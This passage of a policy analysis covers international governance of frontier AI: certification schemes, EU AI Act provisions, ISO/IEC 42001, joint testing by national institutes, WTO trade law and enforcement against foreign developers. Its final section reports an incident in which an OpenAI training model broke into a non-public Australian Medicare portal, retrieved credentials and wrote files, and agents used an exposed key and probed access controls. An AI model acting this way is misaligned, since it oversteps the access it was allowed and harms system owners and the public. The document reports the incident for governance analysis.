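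Certified states would enforce the certificate through trade restrictions. They would allow the import or sale of an AI product only if all the AI in its supply chain came from certified states. They could therefore turn away a car from a certified state because its designers had used a model from an uncertified one. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and AI models to uncertified states, and share information so that a buyer refused by one country could not buy from another.

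In a stronger version of the plan, a state would have to adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate. Each state would normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing an outsider, but under this rule a state that kept trading with outsiders would become one itself. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack include the import ban among the standards and suggest that a few major states could begin.

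A small state might not be able to afford its own AI regulator, so the IAIO could inspect companies on its behalf. States with leading developers would do their own inspections, which would keep trade secrets at home. But the IAIO would then see little of the models themselves. Auditors reviewing the FAA's rules and staff before the 737 MAX crashes could well have judged the agency capable without noticing that it did not understand one piece of software.

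Some standards would be hard to set without revealing secrets. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the computing threshold should fall, but explaining why might tell rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see intelligence from its members. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a state recommended without giving its technical reasons, though other states would have less reason to trust it.

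The paper supports the plan with results from other fields. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for certifying states, because aircraft and pilot training also improved, and ICAO's audits became compulsory only in 1999. A more relevant result is that the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though this mainly measures whether countries have the right laws. The FATF acknowledged in 2022 that many still had trouble making those laws work.

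Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and other countries have held more since, but no government has founded the IAIO.

### A large state that stays out

The threat of losing trade is weakest against the states that matter most. Let R be an outsider's yearly sales of products that use its AI, s the share that certified states buy, m the profit on each dollar of sales, and J the yearly cost of joining, including compliance and slower releases. If the outsider considers only money, it should join when

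s × m × R > J

Suppose the outsider's companies sell $500 billion of these products a year, a fifth of that is profit, and joining would cost $40 billion. If members buy 20 per cent of the products, a ban costs the outsider $20 billion in profit, so it stays out. It would join only if members bought more than 40 per cent.

The ban also hurts the members. If their customers would have paid up to $150 billion for the products they bought for $100 billion, the members lose $50 billion in value while the outsider loses $20 billion. Both losses would shrink as the outsider found other buyers and the members found other suppliers, but the members might still drop the ban before the outsider gives in.

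With the same numbers, the system could unravel, a risk the paper acknowledges. Suppose the large state has joined because members buy 50 per cent of its products. If a market that buys 15 per cent then leaves, losing access to the remaining members would cost the large state only $35 billion. That is less than the cost of membership, so the large state leaves too, which gives others less reason to stay.

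The United States would be the hardest non-member to pressure. Members would have to shut out many of the best models and every product designed with them. American companies also design most of the chips that members would want to withhold. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, so they would have some influence, but using it would invite retaliation.

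China has a large home market and its own developers. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China already faces much of the threatened punishment. An import ban would also be hard to enforce against Chinese open-weight models, because a company in a member state could download one and use it to design a product without customs knowing. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and point to ways of marking digital files. Those marks may not survive if someone uses the model to train another.

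The plan would work better against a smaller state that wanted to attract developers with lax rules, as Panama attracted shipowners. If such a state's AI companies made 80 per cent of their sales to members, a ban would take away most of their business. However, trade law may also not allow a ban.

A group of friendly states could instead set standards among themselves. They could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but other countries would have less reason to accept rules they had no part in making. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a shared safety commitment. This is a more modest aim, since neither state would have to accept the other's licences.

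### Foreign assessors under the EU's AI Act

Existing agreements mostly address the narrower question of who may test a product. Under *Article 39* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, a body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence from the companies it assesses and enough competent staff.

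The EU would thereby recognise the assessor and its certificates, but not the foreign country's AI law. A laboratory in Toronto, for example, could examine a biometric system against the European requirements. If the system passed, its maker would not need a second assessment in Europe, whether or not the system complied with Canadian law.

The European Commission's *Recital 127*, an explanatory passage in the Act, links this arrangement to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The end of the recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, calls on the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The Commission does not appear to have concluded such an agreement for AI by late 2026.

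Canada is an obvious candidate because a protocol to its trade agreement with the EU already lets recognised bodies on each side certify some products to the other's technical requirements. The European co-operation for Accreditation's *Canada and the European Union strengthen accreditation partnership* reports that the two sides' accreditation organisations have renewed their cooperation agreement, first signed in 2016, and will review it every five years instead of every three. The protocol covers listed categories such as machinery and toys, so it might help the maker of a machine that contains AI. The two sides would have to extend it to cover a stand-alone hiring system.

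Developers have had little reason to press for an agreement, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems and most providers in the listed areas will assess their own systems. Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems. Frontier models come under a different chapter, which does not use notified bodies, so a treaty under Article 39 would not let an American auditor approve Heron for Europe.

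### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already get one AI certificate that is meant to count internationally, under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle the risks of AI. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that is usually valid for three years, and checks the company again every year.

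Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another's work and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. Two international networks organised these agreements, one for certification bodies and one for laboratories, until the networks merged in January 2026. A certificate issued in Boston should carry the same weight in Seoul as one from a body accredited in South Korea, provided both countries' accreditation bodies have joined the agreement for that kind of certificate. Companies and governments can rely on these agreements, but a regulator need not accept a certificate unless its own law requires it to.

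The certificate cannot show that a model is safe, because the developer decides how much risk to accept. Suppose one developer releases a model only if it gives dangerous help with biology in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, while another accepts 1 in 100, a rate 1,000 times as high. Both could get the certificate if they had recorded their limits, made someone responsible for them and followed their own procedures.

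The auditor also examines only a sample of the company's work, on particular dates. A developer could release several models before the next visit, as OpenAI did in 2025. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a similar limit of ISO 27001, the older standard for information security. The standard covers how a company manages security, but AI rules must also cover how a model behaves, including its responses to prompts that nobody tried during certification.

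Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The June 2026 dispute over Fable was about what a user could do after getting past one of the model's safeguards, and the certificate could not have settled it. The case of the breast-implant maker PIP, whose quality system was also certified, is a more serious warning about relying on such certificates.

A host state could still use the certificate for part of its review, such as checking whether the developer has a procedure for handling incidents and staff responsible for it. Even this use is limited in the EU, where European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights.

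Wasi and colleagues propose attaching a standard, machine-readable file to each AI system. The file would report measures of bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, and could spare a company from filling in similar forms for several governments. But none of these measures would show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which would be the main concern of a frontier licence.

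### Joint testing by national institutes

National AI institutes address that question more directly because they test the models themselves. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop a common approach to testing, using shared methods and infrastructure. TIME's *U.S., U.K. Will Partner to Safety Test AI* reports that their institutes also planned to exchange staff and test a public model together. Later that year the institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

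A wider network, which does not include China, now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice.

None of this work obliges a government to recognise anything. The institutes share methods and sometimes results, and each government decides what to do with them. Britain's institute also cannot make an American company hand over a model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a Telegraph report that the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then withdrew the request in October. Early access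 can therefore depend on the goodwill of the developer's home government, even between close allies.

Common testing methods would still make recognition easier. If two institutes use the same questions, software and number of attempts, a host state can check a sample of the results instead of repeating the whole test. But the institutes would also tend to make the same mistakes, which would remove much of the value of a second test. They would do better to agree on how to record and reproduce a test while continuing to design different tests.

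The usefulness of shared results also depends on the tests behind them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the IAIO proposal, adds that results vary more when evaluators test several interacting systems instead of a single model. A host state would have to consider whether a foreign result applies to how people will use the model there, for example with different languages and software.

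Many states are not yet ready to exchange evidence of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries and found most weaker on evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

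*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) suggests that better arrangements might take up to five years. Its plan for governments schedules verification systems for months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration for months 36 to 60. A government that began in December 2026 would reach the cross-border stage between late 2029 and late 2031. The schedule is an estimate rather than a record of experience with AI, but the FDA and its European counterparts also took about five years to accept each other's factory inspections.

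### An equivalence test on existing rules

Until then, a government could compare its rules with another state's and accept the parts that match. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, and uses China's filing system because it comes closest to a release decision.

| | Threshold | Risks covered | Timing | Assessor | Power to refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, general-purpose models** | More than 10^25 operations | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; usually a risk report near release | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; the Commission can test later | None beforehand; can restrict or withdraw a model later |
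| **California, SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developer | None |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk | Yearly audit | Outside auditor | None |
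| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | More than 10^26 operations; more duties for larger developers | Much the same harms as California | Report by release; incidents within 72 hours; IVO report every six months for the largest developers | Licensed IVO for the largest developers | None in general; can suspend a model for imminent catastrophic risk |
| **China, public service filing** | No compute threshold; services that can influence public opinion | 31 risks, mainly in the content and data | Before public launch | Company or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator | Yes, in practice |

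A foreign rule should count as equivalent only if it covers the same models and risks, applies at least as early, and requires an equally independent assessor. If the home rule ends in a decision on release, the foreign rule must end in one too.

Suppose the EU is considering whether to accept California's rules for Heron. Heron is above both compute thresholds, so both sets of rules cover it.

The risks covered by California and Europe match only partly. Both jurisdictions cover help with biological weapons and models that escape control. But California counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed Heron step by step in an attack on a hospital, European rules would cover it, but California's cyberattack category would not. This gap matters because the dispute over Fable was about help for human attackers. California's list also leaves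 out large-scale manipulation.

The EU could therefore accept Heron's biology test results if the developer recorded the set-up well enough for European officials to repeat a sample, but it could not accept the Californian report as a complete account of the risks. A European risk report might contain all the information California seeks, but it would not meet the state's requirement to publish a safety framework, because developers send much of their European paperwork to the Commission in confidence.

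Regulators could also accept an outside auditor's factual findings from another country. If an auditor in Illinois confirms that Heron's developer follows its own security procedures, European officials need not check this again, provided they trust the auditor and know which offices it visited. The same audit could also be used under the FRONTIER Act if it covered all the federal requirements.

An IVO's overall opinion would be much harder to accept, because the IVO has to weigh the risk against the model's expected benefits. Suppose most of Heron's benefits go to American customers, while a pathogen made with its help could spread anywhere. A European government that adopted the IVO's opinion would be accepting a danger to its own people partly because of benefits to Americans. It could instead use the IVO's estimate of the risk and judge for itself whether the risk was worth taking.

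In most of these cases, a model's release involves no official decision for another state to recognise. When a developer launches a model in California, no official has decided that it is safe. Another state that treated "lawful in California" as a safety approval would be relying on the developer's decision.

China bases its release decisions mostly on content, so a Chinese filing would give European officials little evidence about weapons. An American audit would likewise leave Chinese officials' questions about subversion unanswered.

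### California's provision for equivalent federal rules

California's SB 53 contains a small-scale version of equivalence. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting serious incidents. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and its purpose must be to detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

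A developer that wants to use the federal standard tells the office. From then on, complying with the federal standard counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and breaching it also violates SB 53, so California can still punish the developer. If the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

The FRONTIER Act shows how difficult even this limited comparison can be. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's usual 15 days, but longer than the 24 hours California allows when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office could designate the federal rule for ordinary incidents only, if the statute allows a partial designation, or decide that the two rules are substantially equivalent overall. The question would matter only if the federal law left stronger state rules in force. Representative Trahan's revised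 outline would do so, but the bill as introduced would not.

Congress has passed no federal reporting law for frontier models, so the office has had little to designate. The provision is useful mainly as a template for other governments, because it covers one duty instead of a whole legal system and includes a way to withdraw recognition. Two countries could each pass a similar clause without first agreeing on what makes a model safe, but they would need to require developers to send reports to both governments. SB 53 lets the office designate a federal rule even if developers don't have to send their reports to California, which is tolerable when another American agency receives them. A foreign government would want its own copy, because it might have to protect its people before the home country had finished investigating.

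## What trade law allows when a state requires or recognises an AI licence

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a state to require a licence for frontier models, and to recognise one country's licences without recognising every other country's. The state mainly has to avoid discriminating between countries, and to give those whose licences it doesn't recognise a fair chance to show that they deserve recognition too. Only governments can bring complaints at the WTO, so a developer has to persuade its own government to bring one.

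Suppose that states A, B and C are all WTO members. B requires a licence for frontier models and accepts A's licences in place of its own, but not C's. This policy is much easier to defend under trade law if developers from C can still apply to B directly and go through its full review, because B has then only declined to rely on C's regulator. If B turns those developers away whatever the evidence about their models, it has closed its market to C.

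### Whether a model is a good or a service

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, so B's duties depend on how the model reaches its customers. A robot with the model inside it is a good, but a customer in B who uses the model through a website in C is buying a service. The *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) covers services supplied from one member's territory into another's, and services that a foreign company supplies through an office in the customer's country.

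Downloaded weights are harder to classify. A disc containing software is a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same software is still a good when someone downloads it. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, without defining them. That agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and by May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed to ban such duties permanently among themselves. Neither the lapse nor the ban settles whether downloaded weights are goods, or whether B may require a licence.

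The Korean trade official 고 (2026) points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI combines features of goods and services and keeps changing, whereas the WTO's rules on product requirements assume a tangible product that stays the same. C would probably prefer to call the weights a good, because the rules on goods place a stronger duty on B to accept foreign test results.

### Rules for goods

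The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to compulsory product requirements and to the procedures for checking them. If B requires models in robots to refuse dangerous requests, that is a "technical regulation". B's licensing review is a "conformity assessment procedure", because the agreement's definition of that term includes approval. B would have several duties:

- **Equal treatment.** B must treat products from C no less favourably than similar products from A or from B itself. WTO appeal judges have allowed differences that come entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction, such as a real difference in safety.
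- **No needless obstacles.** B's rules must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if it is not achieved. Safety and national security both count as legitimate. C could argue that identity checks on customers would protect people just as well as a ban.
- **Equivalence.** B must give "positive consideration" to accepting C's rules as equivalent. It does not have to accept them, but it would be hard for B to defend refusing to read C's request.
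- **Foreign assessments.** B must accept the results of C's assessments "whenever possible", provided that B is satisfied they give as much assurance as its own. B can ask for consultations first, and must take accreditation into account as evidence of competence.

B must also base its rules on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. C might therefore argue that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be enough. B could reasonably reply that it is not, because the standard lets each developer decide how much risk to accept.

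Under the procedural rules, a licensing agency would have to handle foreign applications as quickly as possible, in the same queue as domestic ones, and give both the same protection for trade secrets. When a developer modifies an approved model, the agency may repeat only as much of the assessment as it needs to be confident that the model still complies. It could therefore retest broadly after fine-tuning if it could show that narrow changes sometimes have wide effects.

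B normally has to notify other members of a draft rule and consider their comments. In an urgent safety or security case, it can act first and notify them immediately afterwards.

### Rules for services

Under the GATS, B must treat services and suppliers from C no less favourably than similar ones from any other country, and this duty covers nearly all services. B's duties to open its market and to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones apply only in sectors where it has made a commitment, and are subject to any limits B has written into that commitment.

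Many WTO members made commitments on computer services in the 1990s. If B did, those commitments may apply to AI even though no one sold access to a language model then. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered distribution over the internet. A commitment on data processing could similarly cover an AI model.

If it does, closing the market to C is risky. When Antigua complained about American laws that stopped foreign companies from offering online gambling, the Appellate Body decided in 2005 that the United States had promised to open this market, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. A licence that any developer can get by meeting a safety standard is different, because it does not limit the number of suppliers.

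B's licensing criteria should be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure "the quality of the service". That aim suits a licence for accountants better than a frontier licence, which mainly protects people who never use the model. B may therefore need to rely on the general exception for protecting life and health. Under the GATS, C can challenge B's criteria on these grounds only if they also undermine a commitment in a way that nobody could reasonably have expected when B made it. An AI licence probably meets that condition if the commitment dates from the 1990s.

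Some members have accepted stricter rules under a newer agreement. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* explains that participants add the agreement's duties, including objective criteria and impartial procedures, to their own GATS commitments. If B made developers pass a secret test like the one in the American framework of August 2026, it could struggle to show that its criteria were transparent.

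B can also withdraw a commitment after giving at least three months' notice and negotiating compensation with the affected members, but it would still have to treat A and C alike.

#### Recognising A but not C

Article VII of the GATS lets a member recognise another country's licences by treaty or on its own initiative. If it uses a treaty, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join that treaty or to negotiate a similar one. If it acts alone, it must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that their licences should be recognised too. In either case, it must not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

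B must therefore let C make its case for recognition, but need not grant it. To make this opportunity useful, B should publish what it found sufficient in A's licences, accept evidence from C on the same points and give reasons for its decision. If B recognised A's licences after a two-week visit but asked C for five years of records, C would have a strong complaint. B must also tell the WTO about recognition talks before they become substantive, so that other members can ask to join.

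Article VII covers the licensing of "services suppliers", which fits a licence for a company but not obviously one for a particular model. If the article does not cover A's model licences, B would have to justify favouring A under the general duty not to discriminate. It could argue that a model examined by a reliable regulator is not "like" one that nobody has examined properly. A broad services treaty between A and B could also permit the preference, but one covering only AI would not, because the exception for such treaties requires substantial coverage of different sectors.

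### Exceptions for safety and security

If B breaches one of the duties on services, it can rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV. These cover measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health, among other aims. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether B could reasonably have used a less restrictive alternative. B must also apply the measure without arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions.

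The United States lost part of the gambling case on that last condition. It showed that its laws were necessary to protect public morals, but another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. B would have the same problem if it refused C's models as dangerous while letting its own developers release similar ones.

The GATS security exception lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in connection with military supply services, nuclear materials, or a war or other emergency in international relations. A separate clause covers action under the United Nations Charter. The exception for goods is similar but covers arms instead of military supply services.

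Russia relied on the goods version after it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail. Ukraine complained in September 2016, and the panel published its decision, WTO's *Russia* (2019), on 5 April 2019. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs, but the panel decided that it could review such a claim. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) describes this as the first case in which a panel ruled on that question.

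It then examined the claim in steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or other emergency. An emergency includes armed conflict, whether open or latent, and a severe crisis in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disagreements are not enough.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for the panel to check this. The further the situation is from war, the more explanation it owes.
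3. The measure must have a plausible connection to those interests. If it does, the state decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were connected to it. In 2022, a panel rejected the United States' security defence of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. The panel accepted that relations were tense but did not think they amounted to an emergency. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself when the exception applies.

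As the panels read it, the exception would help B if C were hostile, but not if C were merely careless. If C's regulator overlooks biological weapons, the danger may be severe, but that alone does not create an emergency between B and C. B would have to rely on the general exception for life and health, which requires more evidence. B may withhold secrets that affect its security, but it would then have less evidence to prove that its refusal was necessary.

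### Demands for source code

B's regulator may want to examine a model's source code, but many trade agreements restrict such access. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement bars members from making access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, a condition for importing, selling or using software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, examination or legal proceeding, if it protects the code from disclosure.

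A review of one licence application is arguably a specific examination, but a rule that every applicant must hand over its code looks more like the general condition that the clause forbids. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let American officials demand a model's code before deployment, so applying it to a Canadian developer could cause a dispute.

Exceptions to source-code clauses vary between trade agreements. The clause in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, but it has no exception for inspections by regulators. The EU's agreement with New Zealand suits licensing better because it lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies examine code before or after sale to check compliance with the law, with protection against disclosure. The WTO's new agreement on electronic commerce has no source-code clause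 because the United States withdrew its support for one in 2023.

None of these clauses clearly covers model weights, which people do not write or read as they do source code. B can reduce the risk of a dispute by testing the model on the developer's own computers and asking for code only when the tests leave a particular question open.

### Complaints about AI rules and the state of appeals

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI licence. The closest recent complaint concerns a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that the draft would let the EU designate countries as cybersecurity concerns. According to the state-run Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, China told other members in June that the EU could then exclude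 companies because of their nationality, on "non-technical" grounds, and that this would violate the GATS. The EU could answer that a government's power over a company is a real security risk even if nobody has found a fault in the company's products. A state that licenses AI would need the same argument to exclude every developer from a particular country.

China raised this in a WTO council but has not started a formal case over the draft. Lachmann (2025) found that such discussions, which are meant to defuse tension, increasingly fail to do so, and that cybersecurity and AI are among the contentious subjects.

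If C does bring a case and wins, B may be able to block the panel's decision by appealing. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States will not agree to new appointments, and a decision under appeal does not take effect. Mail & Guardian counts 25 of these "appeals into the void". On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, the group's 102nd attempt. According to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created duties that members never accepted.

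Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* puts their number at 61 in March 2026 and reports two appeals resolved by then. If B and C both belong to this arrangement, C can get a binding decision. The EU and China belong to it, but the United States does not.

Even a binding decision would come late. Ukraine waited almost 31 months for the panel's report, and a frontier model would probably be obsolete by then. If B then ignored the ruling, C could restrict trade with B in return, but C's developer would get no compensation. The rules would still have some influence, because governments often settle. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new cases, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight disputes themselves.

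### Which refusals B could defend

B's best evidence would be a record showing that it asked A and C the same questions and judged their answers by the same standard.

| Why B refuses C's licence | Evidence B would need | B's chances |
|---|---|---|
| C does not test for a danger that B's law covers | A comparison showing that A does test for it | Strong, if C's developers can apply to B directly |
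| C's regulator will not share its files or let B watch its tests | Equal requests to A and C, and their replies | Strong, on the same condition |
| C's tests miss dangerous models | B's own tests of models that A and C licensed | Good if the difference is clear |
| C's government could order a developer to tamper with its model | Laws or incidents showing this, and reasons why safeguards would not work | Uncertain, especially if B excludes every developer from C |
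| B and C are at war or close to it | The facts of the conflict, and a plausible connection to AI | Strong, under the security exception |
| A is an ally, or B wants to protect its own developers | None that would help | Weak |

Test results alone will rarely prove that C's regulator is worse. Suppose B retests 40 models licensed by A and 40 licensed by C, and finds one dangerous model in the first group and four in the second. If the two regulators were equally good, at least four of the five dangerous models would still fall in C's group by chance about 18 per cent of the time. There may not be 40 frontier models from each country to test. B should therefore also examine how C tests models, whether its inspectors are independent and whether it has ever refused a licence.

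B's case is also stronger if it recognises part of C's work. It could accept C's inspection of a developer's security, for example, and repeat only the biology tests. A panel would find it harder to call that a disguised trade restriction than it would with a complete refusal.

### A ban on products made with unlicensed AI

B would find it much harder to justify the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, which would let it turn away a car because its designers had used an AI model from an uncertified state. Two identical cars are probably "like" products whichever model helped to design them, so the ban would breach the WTO's rules on goods unless an exception applied.

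The closest precedent is a dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but not the way it worked. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with turtle-safe nets, and negotiated seriously with only some governments. The United States then began accepting programmes that were comparably effective, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

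An AI import ban would therefore need to accept different rules that are equally effective, and certification would have to be open to every state on equal terms. The ban should also exempt a product whose maker can prove that it used only properly tested AI, even if the model came from an uncertified state, but the proposal has no such exemption.

The legal test would also be stricter than it was for the shrimp ban, which only had to relate to conserving a natural resource. B would have to show that its ban was *necessary* to protect life or health. A car does not become dangerous because an unlicensed model helped to design it, so B would have to show that the lost sales would push C into regulating its developers, which would be difficult if C sold most of its products elsewhere. A ban on the unlicensed model itself is much more directly connected to the danger.

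A current dispute may show how far an importing state can regulate production abroad. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that the WTO set up a panel on the EU's carbon border charge on 25 September 2026, at Russia's request. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. If the EU loses because the charge depends on how foreign factories work, an AI import ban would look even harder to defend. If the EU wins, the ruling would only partly help B, because a charge on measured emissions restricts trade less than a ban based on a country's certificate.

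## Enforcing a licence against developers and models abroad

A state can pass a law covering foreign companies whose products affect its people, but its officials cannot search an office or switch off a server in another country without that country's consent. To enforce a licence against a foreign developer, a host state must therefore act through something within its own borders, such as customers, bank accounts, app stores or data centres. Australia had few such options in September 2026, when OpenAI told it that a model in training had broken into a government website three months earlier.

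### What a host state can reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer with many European customers has a strong reason to comply, but one that sells nothing in Europe has almost none. These rules also generally don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally outside the EU, even if the model attacks a computer in Europe.

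Article 54 of the Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the Commission's AI Office information on request. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the office why. The office therefore has someone in the EU to question, but the representative does not control the model and may hold none of the developer's money. Open-source developers need no representative unless their model has systemic risk.

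Fines work if the developer has assets or business it could lose in the host state. Courts elsewhere will rarely collect them. American courts, for example, generally do not enforce foreign penalties. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

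Suppose a developer has $300 million of assets in state B and expects to earn $400 million a year there for three years. If it leaves and B seizes the assets, it loses $1.5 billion, so it would leave rather than pay a fine larger than that. If it can move the assets out first, it loses only $1.2 billion by leaving. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $70 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $2.1 billion, which is more than either loss.

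B can also give orders to companies that connect the developer to its customers, including app stores, internet providers and cloud companies. In January 2025 the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People who had already installed it could keep using it.

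Brazil combined several of these tools against the social network X. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 and had no legal representative there, so a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block it. He also froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite company with the same main owner, and threatened to fine people who evaded the block. X appointed a representative, paid about $5 million in fines and returned after 39 days. The pressure worked because X wanted its Brazilian users back, but freezing a separate company's accounts was much harder to justify than blocking X.

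Control over chips and data centres reaches furthest because it can affect training as well as sales. But only a few states make essential chips or the machines that produce them, and most others can control only the data centres on their own territory. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (TimesLIVE, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in data centres that would be among Australia's largest and that still needed government clearance in September. If the government refused clearance, the companies would lose a site but could continue training elsewhere.

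### The Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of an incident in June 2026, when the company was training an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It then got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

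OpenAI's models also contacted three other Australian agencies. On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the models had behaved there as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). But OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health database, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

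The delay had several parts:

- **18 June.** The model entered the portal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).
- **About 11 August.** OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing old training records after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* gives the date.
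- **10 September.** OpenAI sent an email to a public mailbox that staff checked only once a day.
- **15 September.** Services Australia, which runs the portal, reported the email to the national cyber security centre.
- **24 September.** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion.

Australia therefore waited 84 days for the email, and OpenAI knew about the intrusion for about 30 of them. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about 27 days, to 14 August. But OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to notice what its model had done, so Australia needed better monitoring of the training as well as a reporting deadline.

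OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It now blocks live internet access in these training environments and gives models saved copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

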